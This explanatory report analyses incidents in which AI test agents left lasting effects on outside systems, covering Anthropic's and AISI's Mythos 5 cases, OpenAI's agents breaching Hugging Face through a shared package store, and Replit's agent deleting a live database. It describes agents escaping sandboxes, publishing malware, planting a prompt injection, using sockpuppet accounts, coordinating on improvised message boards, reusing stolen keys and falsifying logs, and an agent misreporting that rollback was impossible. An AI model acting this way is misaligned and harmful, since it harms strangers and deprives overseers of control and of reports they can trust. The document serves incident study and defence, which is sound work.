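The organisation that issued a leaked credential can sometimes revoke it when the owner doesn't act. GitGuardian and Google examined a million leaked private keys and matched 4.5% of them to certificates, which browsers use to verify that a website is genuine. In September 2025, 2,600 of those certificates were still valid. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 affected organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. The researchers then contacted the authorities that had issued the certificates, and they revoked them all.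 If an agent exposes a stranger's key, the agent's operator can likewise contact the service that issued the key instead of relying on the stranger to read an email.

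## Test agents that published malware and fake accounts on the open internet

In July and August 2026, Anthropic and AISI each reported that agents they were testing had attacked strangers on the open internet. Both were most worried by the behaviour of the same model, Claude Mythos 5. Their reports show what the agents left behind, who removed it and how long that took.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

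Anthropic did not notice the intrusions when they happened. It started looking after 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents involving six runs in total.

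Irregular, an outside company, had built the practice environments in all three cases. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew the connection was open until the review. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have found the problem sooner by checking every route to the internet beforehand or monitoring the logs during the runs.

The first search missed a case because the AI agent used to find the relevant records overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one of them contained an intrusion from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An automated first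 pass picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

The victims learned of the intrusions only after these searches:

| Incidents | When agents acted | When the operator found out | When it notified those affected | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three | From April 2026 | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
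| Anthropic's fourth | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| AISI's | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July | By 4 August, at least for GitHub and its users | 4 August |

The January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. When Anthropic published its first report, it had made contact with two of the three organisations described there, and neither had detected the activity. Until an intrusion is noticed, the owner of a stolen credential has no particular reason to revoke it.

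### The package on PyPI

Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company's systems. A document in the exercise had instructions for the company's new developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, and the model decided to publish malware under the package's name. Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended this kind of solution inside the simulation.

The run lasted 1,881 actions. The model reached the real internet at about the 30th and had chosen its plan by the 69th, but it did not publish its package until around the 1,400th. It spent most of the actions in between trying to get the email address and account it needed to publish on PyPI, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number.

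The model published three versions of the package and was preparing another malicious one when the session timed out.

Anthropic believes that all 15 computers that ran the package belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. If so, the package may never have reached an ordinary developer. One scanner was not isolated well enough and exposed credentials while installing the package, and the model used them to get into a security company's database. The model had not known that the company existed when it uploaded the package.

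According to the July account, PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. In the newsletter *Edition 14*, the journalist Hakan (2026) links to their own news story, with a headline that credits a man from Vienna with stopping it. Both accounts could be right, because people's reports can trigger PyPI's automatic quarantine.

The malware was removed before Anthropic knew it existed. Anthropic later helped with the cleanup by giving PyPI details to help identify the activity, notifying the affected companies and working with those it could reach. It has not said in either account when the security company replaced its credentials, or whether anyone closed the email and PyPI accounts the model had registered.

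Outsiders found the package from the traces it had left. Hakan followed an online group that searches the web for signs of unsupervised agents. On 6 September a member called Boyd shared a document, apparently about a month old, that identified the package as mlflow-ui. Hakan confirmed that this was the package Anthropic's model had uploaded.

### Changes inside other organisations' systems

The other three incidents left nothing on a public registry, but the agents did change private systems.

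In one exercise, the fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 ran it four times and attacked the real company each time. In July, Anthropic reported that the model had taken credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data, and called this the most serious impact it had found. Anthropic did not mention then that the model had also altered the data. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, Opus 4.7 downloaded all the users' email addresses, read private chats and deleted a user's account, which revoking the stolen credentials would not restore.

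Opus 4.7 also found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for "capture the flag"). Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had created them. If so, agents had entered this company's system and left accounts there before the run that Anthropic analysed.

An internal research model lost access to its practice target when the machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It scanned roughly 9,000 addresses looking for the target and broke into one company's system, where it downloaded files and inserted a script for controlling the system remotely. It eventually recognised that the company was real and stopped, but stopping did not in itself remove the script.

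In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own practice target, which made its task impossible. It tried to end the run with the command provided for that, but the command did not work because Anthropic had set up the test software incorrectly. The model tried to give up seven more times. It then gained administrator access to a stranger's machine, collected more credentials, read one person's private information and changed the machine's settings to make it easier to enter. This last change could have left the machine open to others until Anthropic contacted the owner, unless the owner noticed and reversed it first.

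Anthropic's account changed in several ways between July and September:

| Point | 30 July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents and runs | 3 incidents, 6 runs | 4 incidents, 7 runs |
| Time the package was on PyPI | Roughly an hour | Less than an hour |
| Uploads | One package, no versions mentioned | Three versions, with another package in preparation |
| Opus 4.7's effect on the real company | Took credentials and data | Also changed and deleted records |
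| Main diagnosis | Closer to an operational failure | Biased reasoning and recklessness |

Anthropic had to correct even its later account. On 9 September it said that the package had been on PyPI for about 90 minutes and that the research model had entered several systems. The next day it changed these to less than an hour and one system. Operators with a complete log can evidently still get basic facts about lasting effects wrong, particularly when someone else holds the relevant records, such as PyPI's removal time.

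### AISI's agents on GitHub

Of AISI's 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5, 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest used five other models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned acts in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 committed 17 of them, and Sol committed the other two in a single run.

A Mythos 5 agent carried out most of the acts in one long effort. According to AISI's technical report, as Willison (2026) quotes and summarises it, the agent searched GitHub for words related to its exercise and found a real project, which it mistook for part of the exercise. The agent opened a pull request containing malicious code and presented it as a fix for a crash. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, identifies the project as myNetwork.

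Besides the pull request, the agent posted a fake bug report containing a prompt injection, which is text meant to trick an AI tool into following an attacker's instructions. It emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names and sent five file transfers. It also left a fake automated notice telling the next AI agent, falsely, that the pull request had been approved and only needed merging.

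The pull request could have caused harm only if a maintainer approved it, but the bug report could have affected a coding assistant before any person read it. The emails and files went to specific people and did not depend on GitHub.

Then someone warned publicly that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied it and used a second account to post what looked like an independent review in its favour. In its reasoning, it planned to delay that post by a few minutes so the two accounts would not look coordinated. It then thanked the second account for the verification. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) adds that the agent rewrote the repository's history. The run lasted more than 34 hours.

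The agents went further than an offer to collaborate. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a shared GitHub repository that agents from different runs used as a message board, leaving instructions and credentials there. One agent wrote rules asking the others to share any solutions and to be careful with their common limit on requests.

The 10 runs out of 122 are not all independent evidence of what the model tends to do if some agents acted partly because they had found another agent's login.

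### How the attack failed and who cleaned up

People stopped the malicious code before AISI knew about it. SC Media names Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, as the person who warned the maintainer. The maintainer then rejected the change, so it never reached the project's users.

The code ran once, when a member of the public who suspected that it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. According to the technical report, the agent briefly had access to that environment. Someone less careful might have run the code on an ordinary computer. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

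On the morning of 28 July, AISI's own general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation itself, and an agent that attacked the same project over an ordinary connection might not have set off this alarm.

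AISI reviewed all 122 runs, partly with automated scans and partly by hand, and compiled a list of what the agents had done. NSFOCUS puts the runs' total length at more than 212,000 messages. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms of service. By 4 August, a week after the alarm, AISI had reported its joint cleanup with GitHub.

GitHub could take down accounts, comments and code on its own site, but it had no control over the emails and transferred files, which might still be on the recipients' computers. AISI had to contact people directly about those, and it says it contacted other affected parties. GitHub also could not remove an agent's prompt injection if a coding assistant had already copied the text into its notes or a local clone, although AISI has not reported any such copying.

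The two cleanups differed mainly in how soon the operator got involved. AISI learned of the attack while the accounts and pull request were still recent, and could tell GitHub what to look for. By the time Anthropic found its incidents, PyPI had long since removed the package, and most of the remaining effects were in private systems that only the victims could repair.

### Faulty set-up or misaligned model

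In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the testers' mistakes explained the incidents better than the models' tendencies did. The testers had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and practice environments often contain realistic details, so a convincing company website was not clear proof that the company was real. No model appeared to be pursuing a goal of its own, and the newest of the three stopped once it recognised a real target.

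Several facts support this reading. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, and a working exit command would probably have ended its run before it entered anyone's system. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe the exercise had no solution within its intended limits. AISI had not told its agents to stay off the wider internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear before then that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

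AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no such safeguards attacked real targets. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI came from different failures of control, and that treating them as one problem would lead to the wrong fixes.

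The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* disagreed early on with the operational reading. It describes the Anthropic case as a model pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and was "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet must be simulated, partly because the date was 2026, which was in fact the correct year.

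By September Anthropic had written that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps working on the task even when this could do harm.

Part of the evidence for biased reasoning comes from comparing the original run with fresh copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the copies each piece of output from the run separately, without the preceding history, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. Its mistake was evidently not caused by an inability to recognise them.

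Anthropic also asked the model at many points in the record whether its actions might affect real systems. Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers soon after it had committed to the package, but in close to zero by the time it published the package, even though it had by then seen far more evidence that the internet was real. In a related test, the model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told they were private, and in 13% otherwise. The questions were not part of the original run, however, and Anthropic found that their wording influenced the answers.

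The replays of edited transcripts also support this, since evidence of a real target changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than its actions. They weaken the July argument about the research model too, because that model stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the point where it had originally recognised a real company.

AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When an agent's record gets too long, the model condenses it into a summary and continues from that. In the original run, these summaries had described real people with words such as "persona", which passed the mistake on to later stages. The researchers replaced such words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real.

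The researchers let Mythos 5 continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns in a simulated environment. Separately, they asked it whether attacking the maintainer would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise. Once a summary contained about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in all 25 runs with all 16 statements included. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

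These results are hard to explain as a simple mistake about what was real. But the attack was already well under way at the point tested, so the results show how readily the model continued more than how readily it would have started. Other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often continued attacking in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. It occasionally cited its own bug report and pull request.

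Across the ten models in this experiment, 42% of the continuations went on with the attack. In the others, the models typically left in place whatever the agent had already done to the maintainer. Operators therefore cannot rely on a model that stops an attack to clean up after it, and would have to check for artefacts even after a run that appears to have ended well.

The original AISI runs allow a rough comparison between models in similar conditions. Since Sol's two acts came from one run, the other nine runs with unsanctioned acts must have been Mythos 5's. Unsanctioned acts therefore occurred in 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5, 1 of 35 for Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. If the set-up alone had caused the behaviour, the rates should have been more alike. But AISI did not design the runs for this comparison, the models differed in ability, and the nine runs were not independent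 because of the shared message board.

A broader test of 100 simulated scenarios, each run several times, found a larger gap. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 8% and Opus 5 in 1%. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that newer Anthropic models more often suspected their alignment was being tested, which could explain some or all of their improvement.

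*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since assessed AISI's transcripts too and found severe overreach and dishonesty. The models in Anthropic's own four incidents had not tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents, but Mythos 5 did both within four days in AISI's tests. The lack of concealment in Anthropic's incidents was therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave once challenged.

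The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence supports both. The agents could reach strangers because their connections were open, and Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. The models' reasoning explains why some agents used that access to deceive people and publish malware while others in the same environment did not. Closing the connection prevents this kind of lasting effect in a test, but an agent in ordinary use often needs the internet to do its work. It is less clear why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training rewarded finishing tasks even by drawing false conclusions, but they had no access to the details of the training.

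### Self-reported cases and outside review

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and AISI's 10 in 122 is about one in 12. Neither figure measures how often agents attack strangers when they can. Anthropic counted runs in which a model could have reached the internet, but has not published how many had a working connection. AISI gave every agent a connection, along with a difficult task and, in some runs, misleading instructions. Neither organisation ran a control group in which the same agents did the same tasks with clear limits, so the original incidents cannot show how much each condition contributed. The later simulations were attempts to find this out.

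The cases are much stronger evidence that these effects can happen and of the form they take. Much of this can be confirmed without trusting the operator. PyPI and GitHub have their own records of the uploads and accounts, Boyd found the package independently, and Reuters found the student who had given the warning. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check its interpretation of the model's reasoning.

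The operators' statements about harm are harder to check. AISI found no real-world harm in its own investigation, but investigators may not find out if someone later uses a copied file or an exposed credential. The number of known incidents also depends on who looks. Anthropic searched only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search missed the oldest case. Other developers may not have searched at all, so their lack of reports is not good evidence that their agents left nothing behind.

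METR is meant to provide an independent check on both sets of incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic, which was initially for eight weeks and could be extended, gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI announced in August that it planned a METR review, and in November Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that they were sharing the transcripts. METR does not appear to have published its findings on either set by early December 2026.

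## What OpenAI's test agents left behind in the Hugging Face incident

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, an attack that led Anthropic to search its own records. OpenAI had given the agents exercises from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the agents' earliest known artefact to 20 April, almost three months before the attack.

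### Notes in a shared package store

Each run had its own sandbox. To let agents install packages without contacting public registries, OpenAI ran its own instance of Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches packages and stores copies. Many runs shared a login to it, so an agent could save something there that agents in other runs could read.

The artefact of 20 April was a file, and on 8 May an agent in a training run accidentally left another. Its task was to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents that it couldn't open, and it wrote the file during a failed attempt to get online through Artifactory. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note asking any agent that had the database to upload it. By 13 May, other agents had found notes like this and begun adding their own, which gradually created a message board. The shared login already allowed the agents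 to write files, so they could use the board without breaking into anything.

OpenAI had not meant to set tasks that agents could not complete, but such tasks seem to account for much of the board's use. Of ExploitGym's 898 exercises, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board.

By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet through Artifactory, partly by using what others had posted. An internal team noticed the board and some of the unauthorised internet access around then, but agents kept using both. On the same day, agents in an unrelated research project found Hugging Face tokens that their owners had exposed publicly. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and two small web applications for relaying traffic. OpenAI has found no connection between the July attack and the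 repository or applications, and its report does not mention anyone removing them.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. Within about 20 minutes, they had created two administrator accounts that could outlast their runs. They also installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the server. The next day, a security tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, but decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

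### The first clean-up

The agents sent Artifactory so many requests that it stopped working late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised account, unapproved repositories, the plug-ins and changed settings. They took the server offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July they brought a new instance online. They also removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the route that agents had used to become administrators.

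Starting again on a new server also gets rid of artefacts that nobody has found, which deleting them one by one does not. The responders reported one unauthorised account, but OpenAI's later list of events includes two. A new server would contain neither.

The repair seemed to work at first. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new instance failed on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations the next day. But just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the new instance came online, agents used it to reach an open-source project's public bug-tracking site. By that afternoon they also had a new message board, where they wrote their messages as folder names. They could create these folders with only the access they needed to install packages.

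The fullest account of the new board is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI told the investigators that the rebuild had erased every earlier message. The investigators followed one agent with an impossible exercise as it experimented with Artifactory for hours, noticed that other agents were using it at the same time, and worked out that it could ask them for help. If the rebuild did erase everything, the agents reinvented the board without needing anything left over from the earlier one.

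However, the agents' earlier activity may have changed the model itself. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI later found that agents had learned to use improvised channels during training, which had reinforced this behaviour. Rebuilding a server does not change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the earlier activity could affect later runs even after OpenAI had deleted every file the agents had written.

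The responders had also treated the incident mainly as a break-in to one server. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The clean-up removed the accounts, the plug-ins and one flaw, but agents in different runs could still write to a shared store, which had other flaws.

### Reuse by later agents

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the second board, and some 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents in AISI's tests also passed accounts on to later runs, but on a much smaller scale.

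Notes on the board remained available to agents that started later. The agent that created the main board gave its notes to a newer agent that had the same exercise and far more time left. The newer agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents stored copies of their notes on the board in case their sandboxes reset. Others left scripts to send information about the automatic grading to the board after the agents' own runs had finished. METR counted 351 messages connected with these scripts. One message revealed part of the command that started the grading program.

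Agents spread credentials in the same way. On 10 July, an agent posted 14 Hugging Face users' tokens, which it had found in a public dataset. The next day, agents posted a credential for Hugging Face's own servers, and an agent in a separate evaluation used it.

Most of the agents on the board stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The same day, agents stole the key with which Artifactory signs its access tokens. The server accepts a token if the signature is valid, so anyone with a copy of the key can make new tokens. The operator has to replace the signing key, because deleting accounts or revoking individual tokens does not prevent this.

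On 19 July, six days after the theft, agents running on a different internal model found material from the stolen key in a part of Artifactory's cache that they could read without logging in. The same part of the cache held code for making tokens and what they needed to decrypt the key material. They used these to become administrators again. OpenAI points out that the agents did not need to keep hidden software running on the server, because they could make new credentials.

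This is stronger evidence of reuse than the return to the internet on 8 July, because the later agents depended on specific artefacts that others had left. The later agents were in a separate run and used a model with different final training, so they are unlikely to have known about the key in any other way.

Agents also took control of a connected group of servers inside OpenAI that day, read 956 secrets, and created public entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. One created an Artifactory administrator account at 16:48 UTC. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 but didn't delete the account until 00:55 the next morning, about eight hours after it was created. OpenAI's timeline shows that some of the agents' other artefacts were deleted at 17:11, before responders began stopping the runs, but not who deleted them.

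### Artefacts outside OpenAI

The attack also left artefacts on systems that OpenAI did not control:

| What agents left | Where | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for relaying traffic, from 26 May | Hugging Face, under other people's accounts | No removal reported |
| Tools, stolen files and credentials | Public repositories on Hugging Face | Copies remained at a malware-scanning service |
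| A connection to Hugging Face's private network | A customer's sandbox at Modal, a cloud-computing company | Hugging Face cut off access and contacted Modal on 13 July |
| A proposed change to private source code | Hugging Face | Closed and deleted without acceptance |
| Attack files, stolen credentials and a substitute container image | A stranger's account at a service OpenAI calls Organization 1 | OpenAI arranged to preserve and remove the public files |
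| Results and captured data | Public text-sharing and request-capture sites | No removal reported |

On 9 July, agents got Artifactory to cache an image of their own under the name of a trusted one from CyberGym, a related set of security exercises. Any exercise that later requested the trusted image could have started the agents' version instead. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution had worked but found no evidence that anything had run the image. Removing the image completely would have required both clearing Artifactory's cache and deleting the agents' original at Organization 1.

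Agents found the login for the Organization 1 account in a public archive of pasted text. They used the account for storage from 9 to 13 July, and one agent added an image label to an existing repository there. OpenAI found no effect on the service beyond this account. It has not named the service, so people who downloaded something from the account during those days have no public warning to check what they downloaded.

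Agents used an unrelated customer's sandbox at Modal as a base for attacking Hugging Face. On 12 July they enrolled the sandbox in Hugging Face's private network, which gave it standing access to that network. Modal says the agents did not compromise its own platform.

In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two. Agents had used a few more accounts in other evaluations. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners directly. The agents used text-sharing and screenshot sites without breaking into anything, but the results they published there could include someone else's data.

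Agents copied Hugging Face's private data to several places. They downloaded four private code repositories. One agent encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and put them in a public dataset. Agents also copied a private 731-megabyte file into OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI's report does not say whether the company has since deleted that copy.

### What HiddenLayer recovered from two repositories

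HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) shows what a stranger could have collected from the agents' two public drop points during the attack. It counts 544 objects in the catalogue, while *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, HiddenLayer's summary page for the full report, counts 547. HiddenLayer does not explain the difference, but both pages say HiddenLayer retrieved 510.

One of the credentials in the repositories gave temporary access to Amazon's cloud service. It appeared there two to three hours after Amazon issued it and expired at 00:13 the next morning, so a stranger could have used it for only about three or four hours. Another, for a database, had no expiry date and would work until someone replaced it.

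HiddenLayer reported the credentials to the affected party but did not try to log in with any of them, so its study does not show whether the database credential still worked when it published its findings on 31 July. HiddenLayer wrote that responders had shut off the agents' access and dealt with the exposure.

Deleting the repositories would not have removed every copy of the stolen data, because Hugging Face had automatically sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where researchers with a subscription could still get them. Replacing the stolen credentials would make the copied ones useless, but the other stolen information could still help an attacker.

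One file, for example, held 55 sets of configuration data from Hugging Face's servers. The data showed how an internal automation service obtained access to source code, exactly what permissions it had, and which products connected internal systems to outside ones. HiddenLayer calls this a blueprint for an attacker. Hugging Face could make the data less useful by changing the systems it describes, but that takes far more work than replacing a key.

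The repositories also contained five files from an earlier security evaluation of an AI agent, including the agent's private strategy notes and the record of its session. The July agents had copied these files in full from Hugging Face's servers. Later runs could therefore search the records left by an earlier run for help with a test.

HiddenLayer saw only a small part of the attack. The uploads span eight hours and 36 minutes of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, and only some of that day's activity passed through the two repositories. HiddenLayer could not read much of the material because it was encrypted. HiddenLayer collected the files itself from public sources, but notes that examining them cannot independently prove where they came from.

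### How the companies connected their investigations

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

Artefacts the agents left behind linked OpenAI's tests to the Hugging Face incident. After the alarms of 19 July, OpenAI examined the files in the Organization 1 account and found credentials for Hugging Face. It contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so that the company could replace them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised it was looking at the same incident when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. According to OpenAI's report, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials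 and had also come across OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same Organization 1 account.

OpenAI had preserved the files before having them removed from public view. If it had just deleted them, the two companies might have taken longer to make the connection, and Hugging Face would have had a less complete list of what to replace.

Logs that agents had left in the sandbox at Modal also helped Hugging Face's investigators reconstruct about 17,600 actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline of these actions. The investigators deciphered most of the encrypted files.

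### The second clean-up

Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut down six groups of containers. OpenAI also reinstalled the servers that it knew agents had compromised and began rebuilding their whole cluster, along with a database and storage systems.

Those figures suggest how incomplete a reconstruction can be. OpenAI's list of key events gives creation times for only three administrator accounts, two of them on the server OpenAI had replaced on 6 July, so it doesn't show when agents made most of the 22. OpenAI also gives no total for the credentials it replaced, although agents read 956 secrets on 19 July alone.

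This time OpenAI changed the setup that had made the board possible. It blocked the research environment's access to Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from that environment. It also stopped anyone from launching ExploitGym and at first blocked all outgoing connections from the research sandboxes.

Selective cleaning would have been difficult anyway. OpenAI gave METR a copy of the part of the package store that held the main board. That part contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these were messages or fragments of files that agents had shared. METR's check of a sample suggested that fewer than 5% of the rest came from ordinary use of the store. Most of the rest seemed to come from agents looking for ways to cheat on security exercises.

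By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. On 25 July it stopped training and running related models, and on 29 July it found one more version still in use and shut that down too. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. These steps, unlike the rebuild of 6 July, prevented the model from carrying what it had learned to a new server.

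According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed their access and rebuilt the servers they had compromised. It replaced the affected credentials and started replacing others as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unfamiliar activity, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

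Some of the remaining agents noticed these repairs. According to METR, one posted on the board that a stolen Hugging Face token no longer worked. Others treated the loss of access as a temporary fault and decided to wait.

Hugging Face found no evidence that agents had tampered with public models, datasets or applications, and said that its container images and published packages were clean. But OpenAI lists dozens of keys for third-party services among the credentials that agents stole on 12 July, and replacing them would have required work on each service.

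Beyond the technical repairs, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and to release the details of the incident so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### Differences between the accounts

OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and HiddenLayer had different evidence. OpenAI could examine its own systems from April onwards, Hugging Face had its server records, and METR read the agents' messages to one another and their reasoning. HiddenLayer worked only from publicly accessible files. The four descriptions of the incident differ in ways that affect a search for artefacts.

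Hugging Face and OpenAI at first described the attack as an attempt to steal answers to the exercises. METR concluded that agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the grading program worked so they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, about 60 were mainly trying to do this, and about 30 were looking for answers or records from other agents. An AI system classified the agents, and METR did not check the classifications closely. If they are roughly right, investigators who looked only for copied answers could overlook stolen source code and configuration files.

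The accounts also differ on how many credentials an agent posted on the morning of 10 July. OpenAI counted 14, while METR's narrative mentions two. Someone who relied on METR's account to decide which users to warn might have missed the other 12. METR's report covers the agents' behaviour and was not meant to list every credential they posted.

HiddenLayer described a single agent that kept repeating its own work and seemed to have little memory. It suggested several explanations, including that many copies of the model were running at once. METR's transcripts support this one, since they show that hundreds of agents took part. The files alone did not show how many runs had produced them, which an operator needs to know to decide how many logs to search.

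OpenAI learned about the attack a week after it happened and has not published the instructions it gave the agents, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's report contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's timeline includes specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. Hugging Face's timeline will be more useful to other organisations that want to check whether the same agents left something on their servers.

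METR's investigation was independent in that OpenAI did not pay for it, but OpenAI set its scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the reuse of the stolen key on 19 July and the quality of OpenAI's clean-up. METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July, so its account of the erased messages relies on what OpenAI said. METR also saw signs that a later group of agents had rediscovered the second board after 13 July, but did not investigate them.

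OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. Because there was so much material, they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes noticed only much later, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it deliberately. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Operators should therefore check an agent's log against records that the agent could not change.

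The three accounts are also not fully independent. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline and used METR's findings in its own report, while METR took some technical details from the two companies. METR's copy of the message board dates from 20 July, the day after agents had gained enough control over Artifactory to delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, but had no transcripts from that day to check.

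## Lasting changes made by agents in ordinary use

The agents in the previous cases were taking tests, some with safeguards off. Most people leave the safeguards on and use agents for ordinary work, such as fixing a website. Agents doing this work have deleted live data, published a personal attack and added faulty code to shared projects.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

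The agent then falsely told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version of a project, could not recover the data. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent claimed it had destroyed every version of the database, but that "the rollback did work". The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented that a rollback covers database changes. Replit's documentation also warned that a rollback discards everything done since the restored version, so the user can lose legitimate work.

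The agent also said it had destroyed months of work, although NDTV reports that the whole experiment lasted 12 days. If Lemkin had believed the agent about the rollback, a reversible deletion could have become permanent. Replit's chief executive promised a refund and an investigation, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

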